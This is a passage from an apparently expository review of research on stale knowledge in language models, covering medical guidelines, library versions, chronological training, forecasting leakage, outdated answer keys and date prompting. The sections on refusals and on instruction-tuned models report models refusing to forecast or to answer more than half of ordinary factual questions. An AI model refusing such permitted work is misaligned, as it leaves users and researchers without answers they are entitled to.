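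Guan and colleagues also changed the year in each question so that the outdated recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to 25 to 54% of what it had been for current recommendations. Repetition alone does not seem to explain this drop, since older recommendations have had longer to circulate. The researchers suspect that models forget older knowledge during training.

A model could also have learned both recommendations but not when each applied, and then chosen the one with better medical support. Another test supports this explanation. The researchers took guidelines that had changed once and asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. An ideal model would switch its answer in the year of the change. GPT-5 switched at about the right year for 3.6% of the changes. For 12.7%, it endorsed the current recommendation and rejected the old one in every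 year. For most of the rest, its answers varied from year to year with no clear pattern.

### Changing code

Programming offers a cleaner test because software libraries have numbered releases, and anyone can check what each one contains. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracks 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Programmers use a library through its interfaces, the named functions and classes it offers, each with a fixed list of inputs. The paper classifies an interface as stable if it is identical in every version covered, and as evolving if a release added, changed or removed it.

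The benchmark has about 124,000 test items of three kinds. The model fills in a missing call in real code from GitHub, names an interface from a description with the name blanked out, or lists all of an interface's inputs for a given version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba answered without tools and without time to reason first. Their scores on stable interfaces were nearly the same for every version, but their scores on evolving interfaces were lower and fell further behind with each newer version.

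Cipollone and colleagues tested whether the cutoff caused this by sorting releases into ten-month intervals relative to each model's published cutoff. For models whose cutoff fell within the period, scores on evolving interfaces dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by 8.3 more after it. More than a third of the total drop therefore happened while the training data still covered the releases.

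Nearness to the cutoff could drive the decline without affecting stable interfaces, although the researchers argue otherwise. A stable interface is the same in old and new releases, so a model that has never seen the newest release will still get it right. The flat accuracy on stable interfaces does rule out another explanation, that questions on newer releases are harder in general. The results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are better evidence on the cutoff's role. Their cutoffs, in August and December 2025, come after every release in the benchmark, so none of their mistakes can come from a release too recent for their training data. All three still did worse on evolving interfaces than on stable ones, and the gap grew towards the newest releases.

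Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training. Newer models' results fit this explanation, since they do better on the same releases, and GPT-5.5 has the narrowest gap. But newer models are also better in general, and interfaces that a library adds late in its life may be more specialised and so harder to learn. The three Qwen3.5 models, which share their training data, declined at almost the same rate, although the largest has about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger models did better on every release.

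Turning on reasoning helped only a little. On PyTorch, the gap between stable and evolving interfaces for GPT-5.1 grew from 7.5 points on the oldest release to 24.8 on the newest without reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap grew from 5.6 to 11.5 points without reasoning and from 4.7 to 10.9 with it.

A programmer who uses such a model may get no warning, because old calls often still run in a newer version and the code works, or appears to. In one run, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 coding problems that each stated the library version, and the model never searched.

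### Training in date order

The studies of guidelines and code tested finished models, whose developers had chosen the training data. Fabre and colleagues, at the French laboratory Kyutai, tested the effect of the data directly by training two models of 6 billion parameters, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text in 24 European languages. They trained one on the snapshots in random order, as is standard, and the other in chronological order.

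The chronological model read about 315 billion tokens from each year, 2018 through 2025. After each year, the researchers saved a copy and trained it for a final 30,000 steps. This gave eight usable models, one with training data ending in each year. On general tests of language and knowledge, the chronological model trailed the shuffled one for the first half of training, then caught up and finished at least as well.

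KairosQA is a set of 7,167 questions that test for dated facts, drawn from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It covers only facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, and only the fifth of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. About 40% of the questions are about which team a sportsperson played for, and about a fifth are about who won an award. Others are about head coaches or political offices, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year (James Borrego in 2019, Charles Lee in 2024). Any year can be inserted into the questions, and dropping those with no valid answer for 2024 leaves 6,315.

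In the main test, the researchers take whichever of four possible answers the model rates most probable. Most of the wrong options are correct for nearby years, so knowing the subject isn't enough. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. In a second test, the model writes its own answer.

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Its accuracy then fell steeply, nearly to the level of guessing, on questions about 2024, although its training data ran to the end of that year. Checkpoints from earlier in its training had the same pattern, so training on more text of the same mixture would not have fixed it. The shuffled model's results resembled those of the chronological models that ended in 2020 and 2021. Fabre and colleagues suggest that old facts had the advantage because they recur in one snapshot after another.

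Each model trained on text in chronological order did best on questions about the year just before its training data ended. For the model that read text up to 2025, accuracy was 34.1% on questions about 2018, dipped to 32.4% for 2020, and rose to 38.6% for 2024 and 38.3% for 2025. On questions about 2023 and 2024, it beat larger open models that had trained on shuffled text. All the open models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, got worse as the questions got newer. Within a model family, larger models were more accurate across all years, but their accuracy still fell on newer questions.

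These scores are low. Given only two options for 2024, the final chronological model chose correctly about 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Scores also varied with the popularity of the subject. When the model wrote its own answers, its F1 score for 2024 was about 0.4 on the most popular tenth of subjects but only 0.10 to 0.15 on the less popular half. This gap is expected if knowledge depends on repetition, and it appears even though the dataset left out the least popular subjects.

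The two training sets cover different years, which weakens the comparison. The shuffled model, which the group had trained before this project began, used snapshots from 2020 to 2024, while the chronological model used snapshots from 2018 to 2025. Fabre and colleagues argue that the extra early snapshots are of lower quality and gave the chronological model no advantage. They tested both models only on facts up to 2024 because the shuffled model had no 2025 text. But pages collected in 2025 contain a lot of information about 2024, and only the chronological model was trained on them, so part of its lead on 2024 facts must come from this extra year of text.

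A fairer comparison uses the chronological model whose training data ended in 2024. It was trained on fewer tokens than the shuffled model, both in total and per year (about 315 billion per year against roughly 500 billion, if the shuffled model's text was evenly spread). Like the other chronological models, it did best on the year before its data ended, 2023, while the shuffled model's best recent year was 2020. Both models had text up to 2024, so an extra year of data can't explain this difference. The order of the text probably explains it, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

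Training in date order comes at the expense of older facts, and Fabre and colleagues tried two ways of getting them back. One was to average the parameters of the yearly models, in the hope of combining what each knew. These are the accuracies in the four-option test, in per cent:

| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final chronological model | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
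| Equal average of all eight | 29.7 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
| Average with each year weighted twice the one before | 32.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 29.6 |

Both averages performed worse than the final model on every year, including the early years on which they were meant to restore performance. The equal average did no better than guessing on recent years.

The other method was replay, in which the researchers mixed equal parts of new 2025 text and educational text from 2020 for the last 30,000 steps. The model got slightly better at older questions, but only in the four-option test, and it got worse on 2021 to 2025. Changing the proportions only moved the loss from one period to another.

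## When scores fall on newer questions, is outdated knowledge the cause?

Outdated knowledge should lower a model's scores on newer questions, but other causes can lower them too. Answers to the older questions may have leaked into the model's training text and raised its scores on them. The newer questions may be harder, or the model may refuse more of them. The stated cutoff may be wrong, or the answer key may be out of date. Daily Oracle and most other date-stamped question sets test finished models without a control model, so any of these problems could explain part of the fall.

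### Comparing one model's fall with another's

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stale model correctly answers 60% of questions about 2023 and 48% of questions about 2025. A second model, whose training text covers both years, falls from 62% to 57% on the same questions. The second model isn't out of date for either year, so its 5-point fall is an estimate of how much harder the newer questions are. About 7 points of the stale model's 12-point fall are therefore due to staleness. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences.

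This comparison assumes that the stale model would also have fallen by 5 points if it had trained on recent text, and this can be wrong in either direction. Many models know less about the last year or two before their cutoff than about earlier years. If that is true of the second model, some of its 5-point drop comes from knowing too little about 2025, and the effect of staleness is more than 7 points. A weak second model causes the opposite error. If it scores 28% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%, its score can hardly fall, however hard the questions become. We would then attribute nearly all 12 points to staleness.

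### Leaked answers

Researchers often test forecasting on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. If a model's training text reports the outcome, the model can recall it instead of forecasting, and its score on older questions will be too high. Researchers call this leakage. A test of what a model knows about the news, however, is meant to measure recall. A drop in accuracy at the training cutoff can therefore reflect missing knowledge in a news test and the end of leakage in a forecasting test.

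A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that models can fail this check even when leakage is impossible. The study gave five leading models yes/no questions from forecasting sites, all with outcomes that became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. It compared the squared error of each forecast, known as the Brier score, with that of the crowd's forecast. Four of the five models still did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the earlier half of their questions, by up to 0.061. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the models having more information about the months just after their cutoffs than about later ones. But the gaps all collapsed when the five models were scored on the same period, so the mix of questions may also have contributed.

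Researchers have proved that nobody can separate leakage from genuine knowledge using a model's scores alone, however many questions there are. The observed error on older questions is the error the model would make without leaks, minus whatever help the leaks gave. A larger leak-free error fits the data equally well if the leaks helped more. Telling leakage from knowledge requires evidence from outside the test, such as a control model or the cutoff date. Genuine knowledge should thin out gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in scores there is a sign of leakage.

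The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drop at their training cutoffs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems dated by contest. Relative to models with 2025 cutoffs, the share of problems solved fell by 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and by 9.5 points for Claude at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested. Solving these problems takes no knowledge of the news, so the most likely cause is that the models had memorised solutions to older problems.

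On the forecasting questions, none of four newer models had a significant drop at its own cutoff in the main comparison, though that comparison could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. GPT-5.5 did have a drop of 0.078 in a second comparison, which used forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time. For Qwen3.5-35B, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage with GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

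Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose that a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the right answer removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error. In absolute terms, the gain is largest on questions that the model would otherwise have got badly wrong.

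Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B further on the same 95 million tokens, except that the news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The copy that read the outcomes had lower error, by about 0.01 on questions covered by one document and by 0.063 on questions covered by 64. The copy that never read them still beat the original model by 0.036 on questions about those topics. Recent text therefore helps a forecaster even when it doesn't contain the answer, and a stale model lacks that help.

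### Puzzles from before and after the cutoff

Stale knowledge of the news shouldn't matter much for riddles and ciphers, so a fall on newer puzzles needs another explanation. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, collected 23,777 puzzles from a website where people post puzzles for each other and mark the correct solution. They gave nine models the same 255 puzzles, including 163 posted by the end of 2020 and 56 posted in May and June 2026. All nine did worse on the new ones (accuracy in per cent):

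| Model | Stated cutoff | Posted by 2020 | Posted May–June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5 | 32.0 | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 61.3 | 53.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 |
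| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 or earlier | 29.6 | 19.6 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6 | 53.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | April 2026 or earlier | 54.9 | 36.5 | 18.4 |

Scores fell by 15 points on average for the three models whose stated cutoffs reach into June 2026, and by about 11 for the other six. If missing text from May and June were the main cause, the scores of those three models should have fallen less.

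That leaves two explanations, which Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate. The new puzzles may be harder, or the models may have memorised solutions to the old ones, which have been online for years. Stated cutoffs in June 2026 don't rule out memorisation, since a model may have read very little text from the two months before its cutoff. In a small check, the researchers withheld the images from puzzles that include them, so that a model would often need to remember the solution. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 31.6% of the 20 newest of these puzzles and 25.5% of the 49 oldest. This counts against memorisation, which should have favoured the old puzzles.

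The falls are also uncertain. With only 56 new puzzles, each has a standard error of about 8 points, and only the three largest are more than twice that. The falls in nine models' scores are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because all the models took the same 56 puzzles and tend to fail on the same ones.

### Scores that drift on old material

Scores can also change from year to year when the model's training text covers the whole period. Thomas and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, closed-book questions from StreamingQA, which is based on news articles from 2007 to 2020. The articles were published years before either model's cutoff, and both models did better on questions from later articles. Both did worse on newer papers in SCIDOCA, where a model reads a paragraph from a scientific paper and picks from a list the papers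 that the paragraph cites. The list contains every paper cited in the source paper, so the task gets harder if newer papers have longer reference lists. That may explain the decline, though Thomas and colleagues don't test it.

The same kind of drift appears in a test where models judge whether a Reddit post's image and title are genuine. Two Gemma 3 models scored substantially higher on posts from 2019 than on posts from 2012, though all the posts predate the models' training cutoff. Rising or falling scores are therefore normal even when a model's knowledge isn't out of date.

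Thomas and colleagues tested how much such drift matters by running 19 versions of open models on 12 dated datasets, including medical questions, patents and court decisions. They predicted each model's next yearly score from its earlier ones. Predictions based on the latest year's score were off by 2.0 points on average, and those based on the average of all earlier years were off by 3.1. The older the score, the worse it predicted the next one. Averaging over old years can also lead to choosing the wrong model. On a task of sorting paper titles by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest long-run average in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them.

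Much of the drift affected every model. In the monthly version of the experiment, using the latest month's score instead of the long-run average reduced the prediction error by 19.8%. When the researchers removed the error shared by all 19 models, the reduction was only 3.3%. So the latest score mostly added information about how hard the questions had become, which a difference in differences is meant to remove by comparing against a second model.

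### Do newer models decline faster?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, concluded that stronger and newer models lose accuracy faster after release, a decline they call temporal degeneration. They define temporal generalisation as a model's ability to handle past, present and future contexts. A model has a nostalgia bias if it does better on questions from well before its release than on those from around its release, and a neophilia bias if it does worse.

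FreshBench has 2,769 questions from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, the earliest from September 2015 and the latest settled in October 2024. It uses a model's release date as the cutoff. This rules out leaked answers to later questions, but the period before the cutoff then includes several months of news that the model never read. Nostalgia bias was the most common pattern, and accuracy declined gradually before release instead of dropping around the release date.

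The claim that newer models age faster rests on comparisons like these. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 0.49 before its release to 0.33 after it, a relative decline of 33%. GPT-4o fell from 0.62 to 0.39, or 37%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.63 to 0.35, or 44%. But the scores after release cover different months for different models, and GPT-4o's covers only July and August 2024. On questions from those two months, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.36, against 0.60 before its own release. That is a drop of 0.24, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 0.23. Harder questions in those months would explain GPT-4o's decline at least as well as faster ageing.

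Dai and colleagues criticise FreshBench for reporting accuracy only from January 2023 to August 2024. They also note that questions from forecasting sites are scarce in the early years, often poor, and unevenly spread over time. The sample is also small. If the 2,769 questions were spread evenly over nine years, each two-month score would rest on about 50 questions and have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

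Zhu and colleagues also measured how well models predict new text. On BBC news, the correlation between a model's size and how fast its predictions worsened was −0.04, practically zero. On Wikipedia it was 0.50, but nearly all the Wikipedia text they sampled was about history, so the correlation is hard to interpret as a sign of ageing. Abstracts on arXiv became much easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people had begun to write more like language models, which would hide staleness in the same way that machine-written web text does.

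### Refusals and unfinished answers

Some of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested refused to forecast, so the standard prompt promised a $200 tip and encouraged guessing. Other prompts, such as one that asked the model to recall the event from a future vantage point, barely changed Yi-6B's scores but generally raised Qwen2.5-7B's. Part of a measured decline may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 0.23 before release to 0.07 in July and August 2024, while the larger Claude 3 Opus fell from 0.53 to 0.36. Refusals may be one reason for such low scores.

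Excluding unanswered questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because models tend to leave the hardest ones unanswered. Sharma and colleagues excluded puzzles when a model exceeded a ten-minute limit. When they reran some of these and included the results, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 50.6% for Grok 4.7 and from 65.0% to 62.9% for Kimi K3. Researchers can report scores with and without the unanswered questions, as Dai and colleagues did for refusals.

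### Cutoffs that leak

In tests, a model's knowledge often becomes sparse before its stated cutoff, but it can also extend past that date. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said it knew of no meeting. When the hidden instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered correctly with 15 November. This doesn't prove that its knowledge extended past October, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting that month and the model could have guessed the date.

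The cutoffs that developers publish to warn users may cover only the pretraining text. Newer facts can also come from later training data, such as people's ratings of answers, and from the instructions a company adds to its chatbot. The instructions for Claude's app reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date as the safe limit, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Either choice leaves fewer test questions, especially as cutoffs move closer to release dates.

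Leaks can also come from outside the model. Researchers who let a model search the web during a forecasting test usually restrict the search to pages from before the event, but search engines often get dates wrong. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19.

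The choice of questions can reveal answers too. If a researcher collects only questions settled by January 2024, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because "no" couldn't be settled until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason. Because these questions are easy to guess, they could hide a decline in scores if many of them are among the newest.

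### Answer keys that go out of date

Sometimes a model loses points because the test is out of date. The answer key of SelfAware, a 2023 set of questions, gives China as the world's most populous country. A model that correctly answers India is marked wrong, while one trained on older text is marked right.

To see how common this is, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used a language model to pick out the questions in five popular tests whose answers can change. They then searched the web for the current answers in July 2025 and compared them with the keys. The last column, which multiplies the two before it, gives the share of each whole test with an outdated key:

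| Test | Released | Answers that can change | Of those, outdated | Outdated share of whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The main finding, that 24 to 64% of answers are outdated, applies only to questions whose answers can change. Even for those questions, the range is probably too high, because people who checked a sample of the search results judged about a tenth of them wrong.

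Jiang and colleagues also calculated how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the answer key was outdated. Across eight models, this happened on 8 to 24% of the changeable questions. The highest rate was 24.06%, for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, where 24.19% of the keys were outdated. These figures imply that the model gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key, which is hard to believe because it matched the current answer on only 37% of all the changeable questions. GPT-4o mini had also extracted many of the "current" answers from the search results, which may have made them resemble its own.

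An outdated answer key makes newer models look worse than they are on an old test. It can also hide how out of date a model is: if the key is outdated for the older questions in a set, a model that knows the current answers loses points on them, so its drop in score on newer questions looks smaller. Writing the date into each question, as Daily Oracle does, largely avoids the problem because the answer for that date doesn't change.

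## Does it help to tell a model the date?

A question that includes a date has one right answer, but a model can use the date only if it has learned which facts belong to which years. Most training text doesn't help much with this. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 3.9% of the sentences in one collection of news articles mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. A page's publication date is usually in its address or code, but standard training ignores it.

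The words "LeBron James plays for the" are followed by "Cavaliers" in some training documents and "Lakers" in others, often with little in the text to indicate which comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three quarters of the documents have "Cavaliers" and a quarter have "Lakers". The average loss on that word is lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives the two teams probabilities of 75% and 25%. A model that gave 99% to the Lakers, the current team, and 1% to the Cavaliers would have a loss of about 3.46, because it would be badly wrong on three documents out of four. Training therefore pushes the model towards an average of the answers from different years. If each document came with its year, the model could give nearly all the probability to the Cavaliers in 2016 and to the Lakers in 2019, and the loss on the word would fall towards zero.

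### Putting the year into the training text

Dhingra and colleagues at Google tested whether telling a model the date helps by adding the year to the text. They first built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements from Wikidata covering 2010 to 2020. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" has the answer Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. Other statements are about employers, political parties, head coaches and political offices.

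They then took Google's T5 model, in a version with about 770 million parameters, and trained it for another 300,000 steps on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. The model had to fill in names and dates that the researchers had blanked out. One version got the text without dates. Another got the year at the start of every input, as in "year: 2014". For comparison, the researchers also trained nine separate models, one on each year's articles. These are the F1 scores, which here measure how many words an answer shares with the right one:

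| Version | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News blanks, 2010–18 | News blanks, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Year added to the text | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

Telling the model the year raised the TempLAMA score over all eleven years from 26.6 to 28.2. This is a small gain given that the undated model didn't get the year at test time either, so it couldn't tell a question about 2012 from one about 2019. Most of the errors were probably about facts that none of the models had memorised.

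The errors that the dated model corrected look like averaging. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, the undated model answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016 and was in the news throughout the later years of its training text. The dated model answered David Cameron. Compared with the yearly models, the undated model also did worse on answers that were valid for less than five years and better on longer-lasting ones.

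Adding the year helped larger models more. It didn't help at 110 million parameters (20.7 without the year, 20.5 with it), but it raised the score by 1.6 points at 770 million and 2.1 points at 11 billion. These models are old, and even the largest is far smaller than the models people now use, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

### Guessing about later years

None of the models predicted the TempLAMA facts that changed after the training period. The dated model scored higher on 2019 and 2020 because it was better at carrying forward facts that had stayed the same. (T5's original web text was collected in April 2019, so all the models may have known a little about that year.)

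Dhingra and colleagues tested whether models are sensibly unsure about the future. They wrote 86 statements about future years, such as where the Space Needle will be in 2022 and where the NBA All-Star Game will be. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. A T5 model without the extra news training was about equally confident about every kind of statement, however distant the year. The models trained on news were less certain about later years, especially about things that change often. For facts that rarely or never change, the dated model stayed about equally confident for years up to 2022 and became less certain after that. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were so few statements and the researchers wrote them all.

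### Updating a dated model

Dhingra and colleagues also found that updating a dated model takes about a thirtieth as many steps as retraining it. They continued training the 2010–18 models on a mixture of 2019 and older articles. With half of the mixture from 2019, the dated model needed 10,000 steps to match one that had trained for 300,000 steps on all ten years.

The figure is easy to misread because the updated model had already been trained for 300,000 steps on the older articles. Both it and the "retrained" model started from the public T5 model, so neither count includes the original pretraining. The method is also a form of replay, so the developer has to keep the old text.

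Dates mainly help the model keep what it already knew. The undated model also learned about 2019, but it got worse on 2010 to 2018. The dated model lost hardly anything on those years as long as no more than 60% of the mixture was new. This makes sense, because a sentence labelled 2019 doesn't contradict one labelled 2014.

The main obstacle to using this method more widely is that it needs dated text, and ordinary web pages often have only a crawl date. Training on snapshots in date order, as Fabre and colleagues did, has the same problem. Even news articles can describe events from other years, so their dates are only a rough guide.

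### Steering a finished model towards a year

Most models were trained on undated text, so a more practical question is whether developers can steer them towards recent facts after training. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Set the Clock* with Llama 2, a Meta model whose training data ends in September 2022. Their question set, TAQA, has 20,148 questions based on Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers found that 185 of a random sample of 200 were correct.

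On questions that don't mention a year, Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, three years before its cutoff. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't help. Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, scored 16.2 against the correct answers for 2022, compared with 17.2 for Llama 2 itself.

Zhao and colleagues tried three remedies on the version with 70 billion parameters. The prompt added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five example questions with their 2022 answers. For fine-tuning, they used 5,000 questions with 2022 answers and no dates, choosing ones that the model could already get right in some of ten attempts. In adaptive fine-tuning, the target for each question was the latest year whose answer the model seemed to know. In the table, the last column scores each answer against whichever year from 2000 to 2023 it fits best:

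| Llama 2 70B | F1 against 2022 answers | F1 against the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted with 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The paper's improvement of "up to 62%" is relative, a gain of 10.7 points on a starting score of 17.2. Prompting did almost as well as fine-tuning, although some of the gain from prompting may come from the five examples rather than the date.

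The last column barely changes. Llama 2 gave about as many answers that were right for some year after steering as before, but more of them were right for 2022. This is good evidence that steering selects among facts the model already has and adds none. Two further checks support this. Fine-tuning on the same kind of questions with answers from random years did not move the model towards the present, and the gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones.

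The effect of telling a model the date therefore depends on how much recent knowledge the model has to draw on. Llama 2 was easiest to steer to 2019, not 2022, as we'd expect if its knowledge thins out before the cutoff. Telling it that the year is 2026 can at best bring out its answers from 2022. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) introduces ChronosAlign, a set of about 26,000 questions that runs to 2025, for testing newer models.

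### How a year in the prompt changes the answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how this selection works inside four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran sentences built from TempLAMA facts, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", with two different years, then copied the model's internal state at the last token of the name from one run into the other. This shifted the model's preference towards the answer for the copied year and hardly affected the answers for other years. So the model's representation of the player already depends on the year at the last token of the name.

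That change is mostly specific to the person. When the researchers instead added an average "year" difference computed from other people, they got at most about a quarter of the effect. The year also affects the answer through the last token of the sentence, which draws on it directly. The two routes together accounted for 69 to 90% of the year's effect.

Niwa and colleagues kept only facts that a model already got right for at least two years with different answers. Their account therefore covers how a model chooses between facts it has stored, and doesn't apply to facts it never learned. It also covers only English sentences that begin with the year.

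### Setting the date back

If a date selects among stored facts, giving a model an earlier date should make it answer as of that date. Researchers could then test forecasting on past events by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of instruction on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and counted a success when it made the model switch to the answer that fitted the earlier date.

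Telling a model to pretend it has an earlier knowledge cutoff worked for about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who the US president is. It worked for only 19.2% of questions where a later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model told to pretend its cutoff is 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as scheduled. Models tended to answer 2021, although the question doesn't mention the pandemic that caused the delay.

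Models that reason before answering did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53%, compared with 13 to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found further gains from prompts based on recall, again mostly on the indirect questions. A researcher who relies on such an instruction to prevent leakage still takes a considerable risk.

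A safer approach is to keep the later text out of the model. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024, then combined the predictions of only those whose slices ended by the date of the question. This method, which extends the yearly models of Dhingra and colleagues, reduced errors that drew on future knowledge by up to 15%.

### The year a model names and the tense it uses

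Many developers now put the current date into a chatbot's hidden instructions. To test how deeply this changes a model, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model gives when asked with the year its verb tenses imply. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The year its tenses imply is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms.

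The tenses a model uses reflect its pretraining text. In 13 models without instruction tuning, the year implied by the tenses was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The year a model names comes from instruction tuning. Before instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model named very different years in reply to different prompts, and afterwards it always named 2023. Adding 200 to every year in the instruction-tuning data made the model name 2223.

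The paper's abstract reports that stating a year in the prompt changed the named year in 94.6% of cases and the tenses in only 1.7%. Both figures are correct, but they describe one 1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned with a year in its instructions. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Other models varied widely (per cent of target years matched exactly):

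| Model | Named year | Year implied by tenses |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100 | 53.3 |

In most of the models tested, the year a model named was easier to change than the year its tenses implied, though not in Gemma 3 4B. The test is much harsher than normal use because it covers 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, while a developer usually needs to move a model forward by only a year or two. The small OLMo 2 model's tenses always implied a year between 2019 and 2030, so it failed on nearly every distant target. But when its instructions gave the year as 2029, its tenses implied exactly 2029. The paper lists too few nearby years to show how well prompts work in that range.

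Getting the tenses right wouldn't make a model's facts current. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked two OLMo 2 models, without giving a date, for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before instruction tuning, the models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for 4% of the prompts and an answer that had been correct earlier for 81%. After instruction tuning, they refused to answer more than half the time.

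## Does giving a model search results solve the problem?

Telling a model the date can help it choose among the facts it has learned, but can't give it facts from after its training text ended. Retrieval can, because a program searches a collection of documents for text related to the question and puts what it finds into the prompt.

### From a new article to an answer

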